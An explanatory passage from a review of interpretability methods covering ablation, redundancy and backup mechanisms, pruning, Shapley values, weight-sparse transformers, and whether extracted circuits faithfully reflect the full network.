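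Fakhar and Hilgetag compare this to the Sprague effect, first described in cats, in which a second brain lesion partly or fully reverses the deficit caused by an earlier one. They also call the arrangement wasteful, because evolution could have deleted the troublesome input but instead added a loop to counteract it. Their network shows that such a pair can arise with only 51 connections, but it provides little evidence of how common these pairs are in ordinary classifiers, because it is recurrent and evolved rather than trained by small adjustments.

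### Overdetermination, preemption and broken chains

Philosophers knew about these problems long before anyone ablated a neural network. In David Lewis's 1973 version of the counterfactual theory of causation, an event depends on a cause if it happens when the cause is present and would not have happened without it. Ablation tests for this kind of dependence. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability researchers have adopted the theory without paying enough attention to its known difficulties.

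One difficulty is overdetermination, where an effect has several causes that would each have been enough. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. If either one had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so by the counterfactual test neither rock caused the break.

In preemption, one cause produces an effect before another can. Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have shattered it had hers missed. The network with a, b, c and d has this structure because b's route produces the score and suppresses a's route, which remains as a backup. Mueller writes that simple ablation would reveal the active cause and miss the backup. That is right when the backup is weaker than what it replaces, as in the version with a weight of 0.9, but ablation misses both causes when the backup is perfect.

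Mueller's other main point is that A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but it would be odd to conclude that the hiker survived because of the boulder. The same is true in this network. Its score depends on d, since cutting d → output makes every prediction negative. d depends on x → b, since cutting that weight switches d off, but the score does not depend on x → b.

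A researcher who finds that one part affects a second, and that the second affects the output, cannot infer that the first affects the output. Mueller expects this inference to fail often in neural networks because there are usually many routes between two units. An exception is a bottleneck, a unit through which every route must pass. Very sparse networks have an advantage here. In the six-weight XOR network, each input weight feeds a single unit with a single output weight, so it can affect the output by only one route.

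Keeping only the parts of a network that affect its final output can leave out parts that affect a feature inside the circuit. Mueller examined a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. One feature in it, which promotes the next number, had no inputs because the search had kept only parts that affected the model's answer. When Mueller searched instead for parts that affected this feature, he found a chain in which features for particular numbers fed features for sequences of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences.

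### How often effects simply add

Mueller concedes that strict overdetermination had not been shown in large language models as of 2024. When several causes produce the same effect in a neural network, their contributions often add up, so each still has a measurable effect. The spare copy of h₁ supports this, since its effect doesn't show in accuracy but is easy to see in the scores or the boundary. Single removals do fail when the contributions combine through an exact maximum, but that is much rarer.

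*Representation in large language models* (2025) takes a different view and calls overdetermination ubiquitous in both biological and artificial neural networks. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, since that paper treats overdetermination and redundancy as the same thing. Redundancy in the looser sense, where a network can lose a part without failing, is common.

The best-known examples of backup come from language models. Their attention heads copy information from one word's position to another's, and when one head is disabled, another sometimes compensates. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe this for sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". If one disables a head that copies the name across, a backup head starts copying it. But they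 cite a measurement in which backup heads made up for only about 70 per cent of the loss, and argue that the remaining 30 per cent is usually large enough to notice.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sorted the connections into each component of GPT-2 small by how they combine. An AND gate requires all of its inputs, an OR gate requires any one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes its share. On the same name-completion task, removing one connection from an OR gate changed the output little. For AND gates, removing two connections changed it about as much as removing one, while for ADDER gates removing two had a considerably larger effect. ADDER gates also contributed much more to the output than the others, which supports Mueller's concession. But the sorting relied on similar interventions. A connection counted as part of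 an OR gate if removal had failed to detect it, so removing one has a small effect almost by definition.

Mueller argues that ablation can miss redundant components even when their effects add up, because researchers usually ignore effects below a threshold, which turns a graded measurement into a yes or no. Suppose 20 copies of h₁ share its job, each with an output weight of 0.05. Removing one lowers the score at (1, 0) from 0.5 to 0.45. Anyone who ignores changes smaller than 0.1 will discard all 20 copies, although their effects add up perfectly. Mueller also warns that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would not be random and would bias the overall results.

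*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) suggests that redundancy is more serious than Mueller thought. It describes a circuit for the name task with only three connections between components. Removing any one of the three left the circuit's performance essentially unchanged. Removing all three from larger circuits for the task reduced average accuracy to 52.3 per cent. But when the paper split the task into two sentence patterns, according to the order of the names, it found sparse working circuits for each that used none of the three connections.

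Redundancy can also grow during training. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) removed attention heads one at a time from language models of four sizes and tested whether the models could still copy text. By the end of training, no single head in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters met the paper's criterion for importance. The smallest group of heads whose removal destroyed the ability grew from one or two in models that were small or early in training to three in large models late in training. The paper recommends ablating a model soon after an ability appears, before redundancy builds up.

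Some circuits have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for telling living from non-living things, then ran the same search on the rest of the model. In all four models tested, the search found almost nothing else that could make the distinction. The paper notes that a backup could still exist if it were spread over many more connections or needed a different search to find.

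Designers can deliberately make a network redundant. Segee trained networks while randomly chosen units failed intermittently, so that the networks could not depend on any one unit. After this training, in one kind of network whose units each respond to a limited range of inputs, losing any single weight either changed nothing or improved the result. Ablating that network's weights one at a time would reveal no necessary weights, even though removing enough of them together must destroy what it learned.

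### Testing pairs

The obvious remedy is to remove two weights at a time. A network with six weights has only 15 pairs, which are easy to test. A network with 539 weights has 144,991 pairs, which is still feasible for a computer to test in a small network but far too many plots to look at. It also has almost 26 million triples.

A pair is informative when the effect of removing both members differs from the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Meyes and colleagues tested this in a digit classifier by removing pairs of the 20 units in its first hidden layer. When they removed units 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes that it still classified correctly when either unit was removed alone. Some gains in accuracy also exceeded the sum of the single effects. Removing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on fives by 5.16 percentage points, while removing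 them separately raised it by 3.14 and 0.45.

Meyes and colleagues interpret the extra errors as a sign that the two units held the same features redundantly, but error counts alone cannot establish this. In the XOR network with the spare copy, each removal alone causes no errors and both together cause two, even though their effects on the score are exactly additive. Similarly, removing two units that detect quite different features could misclassify a digit only when both are gone, if the digit's margin is larger than either effect but smaller than the two combined. Comparing scores instead of errors would better distinguish this case from redundancy. The pairs they discuss in detail are also the most striking ones and come from a single network.

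*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in cells. Removing two features from the same biological pathway had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 0.59 times the sum. The paper also calls this redundancy, because a third feature adds little once two are gone. But if one part is a spare for another, removing both has a larger effect than the sum, because removing either one alone does little. A joint effect smaller than the sum would be expected from parts on the same route. In the six-weight XOR network, removing x₁ → h₁ causes one error and removing h₁ → output causes two, but removing both causes only two, because the first weight has no effect once the second is gone. Since "redundancy" can refer to a joint effect either larger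 or smaller than the sum, it is safer to report the numbers.

The second-derivative estimate of the loss from the previous section extends to pairs. If the slope of the loss is zero, then removing weights k and l together changes the loss by about

½·H_kk·w_k² + ½·H_ll·w_l² + H_kl·w_k·w_l

where H_kl is the mixed second derivative. The last term is the interaction. For the output weights +3 and −3, with squared error as the loss, each weight's own term is 13.5 and the interaction is −27, so the total is exactly zero. For the two spare copies, the average squared change in the score is 1.5 for either one and 6 for both, because the interaction adds 3.

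*The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (Yu, Serra and colleagues, 2022) builds a pruning method around this term. The method looks for a set of weights whose removal effects cancel as far as possible, rather than ranking weights separately. It starts from several partly random sets of small weights, picks the best, and then swaps weights in the set for weights outside it whenever a swap lowers the estimated loss by enough.

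Taking account of the interactions made little difference at moderate sparsity. With half the weights gone, a small digit classifier scored about 93.9 per cent regardless of the method used to choose them. With 98 per cent gone, it scored 67 per cent with Yu and colleagues' choice, 32 per cent when they removed the smallest weights, and 35 per cent with a second-derivative method that scores weights individually. The surviving weights were not adjusted in these tests. On MobileNet, a larger image classifier, their choice of weights was no better than the alternatives. Some of the gain on the digit classifier may also come from trying many starting sets and keeping the best one. Still, the results suggest that interactions matter most in very sparse networks.

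Interactions can involve more than two parts. One example is a classifier with 20 ReLU units in one hidden layer, trained to tell whether a point in a square lies inside a circle. Most of the units each mark one side of the square as "outside", and a few add a constant amount toward "inside". For a random selection of units, the loss after deleting them and the loss after keeping only them tend to be high together or low together. This is probably because a selection works well if it covers left and right, and top and bottom, about equally. Since the full set is balanced, removing a balanced selection leaves a balanced set. How much one unit matters then depends on which units on the opposite side remain, and a list of single-unit effects, or even pairwise effects, would not show this clearly.

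### Greedy search

Segee also had too many combinations to test when studying faults. A network of 50 weights has nearly 100 million possible groups of seven. Segee instead followed a "worst case path", which meant testing the removal of each weight, permanently removing the one whose loss did the most damage, and repeating this with the remaining weights. The number of tests then grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. In ordinary networks trained on the sine function, a few steps along this path made the error many times larger than that of a network that always outputs zero.

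As Segee acknowledged, the path can miss a more damaging group of weights than the one it finds. In the network with the spare copy, the most damaging single removal, measured by accuracy, is any weight of h₂, which causes one error. After that, no second removal causes another. Removing the output weights of both copies causes two errors, but the path misses this pair because removing either weight first causes no errors.

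The opposite search, which removes the least damaging weight each time, has similar trouble. In the same network, it might remove all three weights of one copy and stop with six. Or it might remove x₁ from one copy and x₂ from the other, then stop with seven because each remaining weight is necessary. The result depends on how the program breaks ties. In the cancelling network, the search would remove nothing, because every one of the 12 removals causes an error. Mueller nevertheless recommends greedy search as a reasonable compromise for large networks, and it probably is one, but the compromise is unnecessary for 12 weights.

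### Adding parts back

Another remedy is to start from the damaged network and restore parts. In the network with the perfect backup, restoring either x → a or x → b after removing both returns the boundary to 0.5, so this test identifies both weights that single removal missed. For the +3 and −3 pair, the network works with both removed and fails after restoring only one, which suggests that neither weight is necessary.

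Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry for activation patching, which replaces signals inside a model with signals recorded on a different input. Noising inserts signals from an altered input into a normal run to test what the model needs to maintain its behaviour. Denoising inserts normal signals into an altered run to test what is enough to restore that behaviour. If part C responds only when parts A and B are both present, noising finds all three and denoising finds only C. If either A or B is enough for C, the results are reversed.

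Chen and colleagues ran both tests and combined the results, which avoids trying every combination. At the same number of connections, removing the resulting circuits damaged performance more than removing circuits found by noising alone, as expected if the combined method captured more of the backups. Its circuits also varied less from one run to the next. However, they performed the task no better than the others when run on their own, and Chen and colleagues admit that this makes their practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

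Restoring one weight to an empty XOR network has no effect, because a signal needs at least an input weight and an output weight to reach the score. The weights along a route form an AND gate, and alternative routes form an OR gate. Restoring single weights therefore works only after removing a small group of suspected weights and leaving the rest in place, so one must already have some idea of where the backup is.

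### Shapley values

*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* takes a more systematic approach, based on game theory. It treats the parts of a system as players in a game. A group of players earns the performance that the system achieves with only those parts intact, and the Shapley value divides the total earnings among the players. If all the weights under study are removed and then restored one at a time, a weight's Shapley value is the change in performance when it is restored, averaged over all possible orders.

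Two weights can be restored in two orders. For the output weights of the two spare copies, accuracy is 50 per cent with neither and 100 per cent with one or both. The first one restored adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so each averages 0.25 across the two orders. Single removal had given both a value of zero. In the cancelling pair, restoring +3 lowers accuracy by 0.25 if it comes first and raises it by 0.5 if it comes second, for an average of +0.125. The average for −3 is −0.125.

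Those last two numbers describe the pair poorly, since removing the weights one at a time reduces performance by 0.5 and 0.25. The description is worse with squared error. Removing either weight alone raises the error by 13.5, but the averaging in the Shapley value hides this dependence between the weights and gives both a value of exactly zero, the same as a weight that does nothing.

Fakhar and Hilgetag deal with this by also calculating an interaction for each pair, which is the joint contribution of both parts minus what each contributes when the other is missing. Measured in accuracy, the interaction is −0.5 for the spare copies (0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5) and +0.75 for the cancelling pair (0 + 0.25 + 0.5). A negative interaction means the parts overlap, and a positive one means they do better together than separately. In the Space Invaders network, the strongest positive interaction was between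 neuron 0's loop and the input connection that the loop counteracts.

By Shapley value, neuron 0 was also the most important neuron, although it had ranked among the least important by single removal. Cutting the input connection alone made no difference, but the connection got a large negative Shapley value because it does harm in every combination where the loop is missing. Whether the Shapley values correct the single-removal results depends on the question. A Shapley value measures a part's average effect across many damaged networks, most of which nobody will ever run, whereas in the intact network the loop is present and the connection is harmless.

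The original XOR network makes the difference clear. With accuracy as the measure, the Shapley values of its six weights are as follows:

| Weight | Accuracy lost when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ → output | 0.50 | 0.142 |
| x₁ → h₁ or x₂ → h₁ | 0.25 | 0.092 |
| Any weight of h₂ | 0.25 | 0.058 |

The six Shapley values add up to 0.5, the difference between the intact network and an empty one. The weights of h₂ get the smallest values because h₂ only corrects a mistake that h₁ makes at (1, 1), and in many of the damaged networks h₁ is not working, so there is no mistake to correct. A weight with a small share of the credit is still necessary, because the network cannot compute XOR if any one of the six is removed.

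The other drawback is the amount of computation. Fakhar and Hilgetag could not go through every order of 51 connections, so they sampled 1,000 orders, and only 100 for the pairwise interactions. In total they tested about 70,000 combinations of neurons or connections. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the method to larger networks and to outputs with many values, such as images, where each unit gets a contribution for every pixel. Similarly, for a classifier with two inputs, calculating a Shapley value for the score at every grid point would produce a map of each weight's average contribution. This could be compared with the map of what changes when only that weight is removed.

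A network with a dozen weights is small enough to list every combination of weights instead of relying on averages. The network with the spare copy has 512 combinations. Removing any one of h₂'s three weights breaks XOR, as does removing any of the seven pairs found earlier, and every other group whose removal breaks XOR contains at least one of these. The network also contains four smaller networks that classify all four points correctly but fail if any further weight is removed. Two have six weights and use one copy of h₁, and the other two have seven and use part of each copy.

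## Whether pruning makes a network easier to understand

With a dozen weights, one can test every combination. With a few hundred, the hope is that the network has become simple enough to read by following the remaining connections from input to output. That hope combines two claims: that a person can follow the sparse network, and that what they learn is also true of the dense network it came from. The evidence for each depends on how the network became sparse:

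- A pruned network loses most of its weights after dense training, and usually goes through retraining.
- A weight-sparse network trains with most of its weights at zero, so no finished dense version of it exists.
- A circuit is a small part of a network, dense or sparse, that someone cuts out because it can carry out one task by itself.

A circuit can be easy to read without being faithful, that is, without doing the task the way the full network does.

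### A digit classifier with 539 weights

One network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and 26,432 weights classifies more than 95 per cent of digits correctly. Lottery-ticket pruning can cut it to 539 weights, about 2 per cent of the total, and it still classifies 90.5 per cent correctly. A flow graph of the pruned network's whole computation, with a box for each operation and an arrow for each number passed between operations, has 963 boxes and 1,173 arrows. The graph is still too tangled to show how the network recognises a digit.

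Drawing each first-layer unit's weights as a picture helps. Some pictures show recognisable shapes, while others look like scattered dots. The later layers remain hard to follow.

Pruning only the two later layers and leaving the first dense gives a drawing that is easier to read than that of the 539-weight network. The weights of each first-layer unit can be shown as a single picture, however many there are, and few connections remain after that layer. This network keeps about 25,000 weights, 95 per cent of the original number, and classifies 93.5 per cent of digits correctly.

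The clearer graph shows, for example, that the score for the digit 2 is the same for every image, so the network picks 2 when no other digit scores higher. The network also seems to work mainly by ruling digits out. Bright pixels near the bottom edge, for instance, count strongly against a 1. This is probably due to the dataset's preparation, which put each digit's centre of mass in the middle of the image, so a top-heavy 7 reaches further down than a 1.

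Convolutional networks are harder to draw because they apply the same few weights at every position in an image, so each weight appears in the graph once for each position. One such network, pruned to 187 weights, classified 80 per cent of digits correctly, and the graph for a single output had 1,659 boxes. Testing every weight would take only 187 single-weight ablations, but zeroing one filter weight would change the computation at every position in the image.

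Nobody measured how well readers understood these graphs, so "easier to read" is a judgement by eye. But the two digit classifiers differ enough to show that the number of weights is a poor guide to how readable a network is.

### Pruned image classifiers

One measure of readability is whether individual units respond to things that people have names for. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, applied this measure to ResNet-50. They pruned the network in rounds, rewinding the remaining weights to their values from early in training, and showed it images in which every pixel had a label, such as a colour, a material or an object. They used a lenient test, counting a unit as interpretable if the area where it responded strongly and the area of some label overlapped by more than 5 per cent of the total area the two covered.

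Pruning did not increase the number of units that counted as interpretable among the 2,048 in the last group of layers. That number stayed about the same until 16.8 per cent of the weights remained, then gradually fell as accuracy fell.

The pruned networks also only partly resembled the original. With 89 per cent of the weights gone, nearly 80 per cent of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70 per cent of those, or a little over half of the originally interpretable units, still matched the same concept. But the test covers only what a unit responds to, not which connections produce the response or how the response affects the prediction, so the computation could have become simpler without this measure changing.

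Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, also examined the computation, mainly in DeiT-III, a vision transformer (an image classifier with the same basic design as a language model). Zhang removed 70 or 90 per cent of its weights and retrained the rest for two passes through the data. The remaining weights fell more cleanly into clusters with few connections between them. A score for this separation, measured against shuffled weights, rose from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 at 70 per cent sparsity and 1.03 at 90 per cent.

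Pruning did not make the circuits simpler. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decision about whether an image belonged to the class. When circuits were equally faithful to their models, the average circuit used 15.0 per cent of the nodes in the dense model and between 15.6 and 15.9 per cent in the pruned ones.

At 90 per cent sparsity, the circuits used about a quarter of the remaining weights, compared with 22.8 per cent in the dense model. Counting weights instead would have given a very different impression, because a circuit had only about a ninth as many weights as in the dense model. The count fell because the whole network had lost weights.

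Other measures did change after pruning, such as how specific a neuron's responses were to one class. To find out why, Zhang retrained a copy of the dense model without pruning it. In 10 of 14 comparisons with models at 70 per cent sparsity, retraining alone had at least as large an effect as pruning. Without the retrained copy, changes that retraining alone can produce would have looked like effects of pruning.

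Pruning also made the models more fragile. When Zhang fixed a random tenth of the nodes at their average values, the dense model kept 76 per cent of its accuracy, the models at 70 per cent sparsity kept about half, and those at 90 per cent kept almost none. A common test of an explanation is to blank out the pixels it marks as important and treat a quick loss of confidence by the model as evidence for the explanation. Fragility can make an explanation look good on this test, because a fragile model loses confidence quickly whichever pixels are removed. Similarly, greater damage from ablations in a pruned network need not mean that its parts have clearer roles.

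Analysing the dense model helped to explain the pruned model's errors. Zhang pruned the dense model to 70 per cent sparsity without retraining it, then restored only the deleted weights that belonged to one class's circuit in the dense model. The restored weights made up about 4 per cent of the weights in the model's main layers. For the class "American alligator", pruning had reduced accuracy from 92 to 48 per cent, and restoring the circuit brought it back to 92. Across all 100 classes, restoring the class's circuit recovered 93 per cent of the lost accuracy with one pruning rule and 81 per cent with another. Restoring the same number of weights from elsewhere recovered at most 42 per cent.

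This is good evidence that the dense circuits contain much of what each class depends on. But each circuit has about 11,100 nodes (15 per cent of 74,160), which is too many for a person to read in full.

### Language models trained to be sparse

Zhang suspects that pruning fails to simplify circuits because it removes weights after dense training has already organised the computation. A network that is sparse during training could organise its computation around the few connections it has. Zhang did not test this on image classifiers, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) had already trained language models with sparse weights in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

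Gao and colleagues trained models to predict Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they kept shrank gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Unlike in ordinary pruning, a zeroed weight could return, because training still updated it and kept it if it had become large enough. They also allowed only about one in four signals to be active at once.

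They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, whichever opened it. The search went as follows:

1. Give every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the signals that run through the whole model.
2. Apply mean ablation to the switched-off nodes, with averages taken over the training data.
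3. Train the switches, but not the weights, to reduce the error on the task plus a penalty for every node left on.
4. Keep the smallest circuit whose loss on the task is at most 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.
5. Count the non-zero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

By this count, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Comparing weights is more informative here than it was for pruned models, because Gao and colleagues chose a sparse and a dense model of equal ability instead of deleting weights from one to make the other. However, they describe circuit size as only a proxy for how well a person can understand the circuit.

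The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

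Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors. The full model did fail on nested lists when they were long enough, as did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is stronger evidence than the size of a circuit, because the test used the whole model and a kind of input that had played no part in finding the circuit.

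Gao and colleagues also found that each circuit was sufficient for its task and, as a whole, necessary. Task performance stayed intact when they fixed every node outside the circuit at its average, but it dropped severely when they removed the circuit's nodes from the full model.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary of the same research, goes further and states that deleting the few connections in the quotation-mark circuit makes the model fail. The test in the paper removes nodes instead. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections, and the circuit uses only nine of them, so removing these nodes also cuts the other 32. The test therefore cannot show that cutting only the nine would make the model fail, let alone that each of the nine is necessary.

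The models are easier to understand, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger with the same number of non-zero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They expect that such models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, partly because the hardware is built to multiply dense matrices.

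The circuits for harder tasks were also messier. Gao and colleagues could only partly explain how a model tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. In the bracket circuit, they removed some duplicate parts by hand and scaled up others to compensate. They warn that this step can hide complications if used carelessly.

### Circuits that pass the tests and still mislead

A circuit can be both sufficient and necessary for a task without working the way the full network does. Suppose the data for the six-weight XOR network from earlier contain only (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). On these points h₂ always outputs zero, so its mean is also zero, and either zero or mean ablation removes it without changing the output. The remaining circuit, h₁ − 0.5, classifies all three points correctly, while removing h₁ instead makes every prediction negative. The circuit is therefore sufficient and necessary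 on these data, but it computes OR, so it classifies (1, 1) differently from the full network.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) found the same problem in language models. Drori trained small sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the main result of Gao and colleagues. On two of the three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, and on the third task, two of them did. The circuits also looked readable. Drori then compared them with the full models.

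In one task, the model completed sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The two names always had opposite genders in the data used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right on 81 per cent of sentences where both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the correct rule. Drori pruned the model 100 times, varying the random starting point and the order of the data, and 77 runs met the target loss. Many of the resulting 77 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender.

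Pruning could even find a circuit for a task that makes no sense. Drori changed the correct next word to "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. A circuit of about 30 nodes predicted the assigned word more than 95 per cent of the time. The ordinary version with "she" and "he" needed only about 10 nodes, but 30 is still very few. The search produced the new behaviour just by choosing which nodes to switch off, without changing any weights.

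Other circuits left out part of the mechanism. In the full model, one attention head finds the name by attending strongly to it. The circuit for pronouns lacks the nodes that direct this head's attention, so it doesn't show how the full model finds the name. In the circuit, the head attends equally to every word, which still works because the signals it copies are strong for names and weak for everything else.

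Some nodes also changed roles. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit. Another detected questions in the circuit, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question. Switching off most of a network changes the inputs to the remaining nodes, so a node's behaviour in the circuit may be a poor guide to its behaviour in the full model.

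Part of the explanation is layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in a transformer to a standard size. Pruning removes most of the signal and the rescaling amplifies what is left, so a circuit can work with fewer nodes. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, circuits needed many more nodes and handled same-gender names better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so amplification cannot be the whole problem. Zhang saw the effect in the vision transformer, where fixing the scale lowered the accuracy of the dense model's circuits by 22.6 percentage points if the circuits had been trained without a fixed scale.

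Drori concludes that the method for finding circuits is flawed and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. That seems fair, since these results don't show that a weight-sparse model is harder to understand than a dense one. But they weaken the case for judging how easy a model is to understand by the size of its smallest circuit, because a search for small circuits can select a shortcut that the model does not use.

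### Replies and possible remedies

Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, although matching a pronoun to a name would then have taken about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post, apparently from the original team, replied that zeros generally gave larger circuits in their experiments, and called the evidence that nodes change roles "very crisp".

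The results therefore do not directly show that the published circuits are unfaithful. But using averages does not prevent the problem, since Zhang used them and still found circuits that assigned images of one class to an unrelated class. These circuits used 19 per cent of the dense model's nodes and followed the false rule on 92.9 per cent of new images. With random labels, which follow no rule, the circuits stayed near chance.

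Zhang's remedy was to reward a circuit for matching the model's decisions instead of the correct labels. This removes the incentive to find a circuit for a task the model does not perform. But it would not have helped with the XOR example, because the network and the OR circuit make the same decisions on all three data points.

Another commenter on Drori's post had seen similar results in other kinds of pruning and suspected cancellation. With enough parts to choose from, a search can remove a set whose harmful effects happen to cancel, so the network gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The commenter proposed removing different subsets of the parts outside the circuit, chosen at random or by an adversary that looks for the most damaging choice, instead of always removing all of them. If the circuit really produces the answer, it should not matter which other parts are present.

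An unrestricted adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual inputs, so the commenter requires it to choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs.

In the earlier XOR example with the cancelling +3 and −3 units, testing subsets would show that the other six weights compute XOR only if those two units are both present or both absent. The same test would not expose the OR circuit, because h₂ makes no difference on the three data points. Only a new input, such as (1, 1), can show what h₂ does.

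Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than mean ablation. It replaces a supposedly irrelevant node's value with any value the node takes on ordinary text, rather than with its average. Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that their circuits had much more trouble passing this test, and they say the circuits are not fully faithful by that standard. They argue that using averages loses little, because unusual values should hurt a circuit's performance far more often than they help it. Drori's nonsense task casts doubt on this argument, because the search in that task selected whichever unusual combination did help.

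Drori also tried to measure faithfulness by ablating nodes individually, finding the 20 whose removal did the most damage, and checking how many of them were in the circuit. All the circuits scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes had no obvious meaning and perhaps only kept signals in their normal range, as a bias would, so Drori was not convinced that the measure was right.

A third commenter questioned one of Drori's starting points, earlier work that solved image tasks just by switching off parts of a network with random weights. The commenter compared this to searching through random pieces of metal until one works as a screw, and argued that a screw's shape can still tell us about its purpose. The commenter also called the earlier work an instance of the lottery ticket hypothesis. The reply was that winning tickets still go through training, unlike these networks, and the commenter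 conceded the point.

### From a sparse model to a dense one

Weight-sparse models are not pruned from a dense model, so the question is whether they resemble one trained separately. Gao and colleagues tried to link the two by training a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one, with maps that translated activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's activation for quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The effect was weaker on a second task.

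Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results suggest that the dense model uses a signal similar to the one found in the sparse model, but they do not suggest that it computes that signal through similar connections.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the connections of two separately trained transformers of the same design, one dense and one with 75 per cent of its weights at zero. Both had learned to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. The circuits from the two models shared few groups of connections, in some cases hardly more than random choice would give.

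The same circuits looked much more alike when Sheng and Fu compared the attention heads in them. But many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule for breaking ties tended to pick the same ones in both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell sharply. Whether a sparse and a dense model "share a circuit" can therefore depend on how ties are broken, which a paper might not mention.

Circuits found in separate searches of the same model can be expected to differ somewhat. When Zhang repeated the search in the same vision transformer, the two circuits shared only about 65 per cent of the nodes that either one used. Without a baseline of this kind, a low overlap between two models is hard to interpret.

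*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) describes another method, which rewrites the dense model's own weights as combinations of sparse parts. According to Zhang, this also gives smaller circuits in language models. The method replaces the original units with new ones, so a reader still has to work out how each new unit relates to the dense network's neurons.

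## From where a weight matters to what it does

A researcher can claim that a single weight matters, that it matters on certain inputs, or that it computes something in particular. Ablation directly tests whether the weight matters, and comparing the intact and ablated networks input by input shows on which inputs it matters. Finding out what the weight computes requires other evidence, even in a network small enough to work through by hand.

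### Three weights with one effect

In the six-weight XOR network, removing x₁ → h₂, x₂ → h₂ or h₂ → output changes the score at only one data point, (1, 1), and the network then computes OR. None of these weights could produce the exception for (1, 1) without the other two, so the unit as a whole, rather than any single weight, stores the exception. The input weights add x₁ and x₂, the bias of −1 keeps h₂ at zero unless both inputs are 1, and the output weight lowers the score when h₂ is active.

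Doubling the weights instead of removing them shows how their functions differ. When x₁ → h₂ is doubled, x₁ alone is enough to activate h₂, and the score at (1, 0) falls from 0.5 to −1.5, so the network misclassifies that input. Doubling x₂ → h₂ causes the same error at (0, 1). Doubling h₂ → output only lowers the score at (1, 1) from −0.5 to −2.5, which causes no error. We can predict these results from what each weight computes, but not just from knowing that its removal affects (1, 1).

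A weight multiplies one signal by a fixed number, so its local effect is always clear. It is harder to know what the incoming signal represents and how the rest of the network uses the result. This is easier to work out in the XOR network, where the inputs have names and there are only two hidden units to follow, than in a language model, which has thousands of unlabelled units.

If a weight matters on practically every input, the list of affected inputs gives no clue to its role. For example, according to Apple's *The Super Weight*, removing one particular weight from Llama-7B, a dense language model, leaves the model unable to produce meaningful output.

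### Writing a rule for one weight

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated the search for the inputs on which a weight matters. They wanted explanations that hold across a model's whole training distribution, because a circuit covers only one task and a weight can belong to several circuits. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, quote an early statement of the goal, to write a short program that "correctly predicts when this weight matters".

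The procedure treats each weight separately:

1. Run the intact model and a copy with the weight set to zero on the same text. At every token (a word or part of a word), measure how far apart their predictions are, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.
2. Collect the positions that account for 90 per cent of the total difference, with eight tokens of context on either side.
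3. Show these passages to a separate language model and ask for a short Python function that returns "true" wherever the weight should matter. Do this 100 times to get 100 candidate rules.
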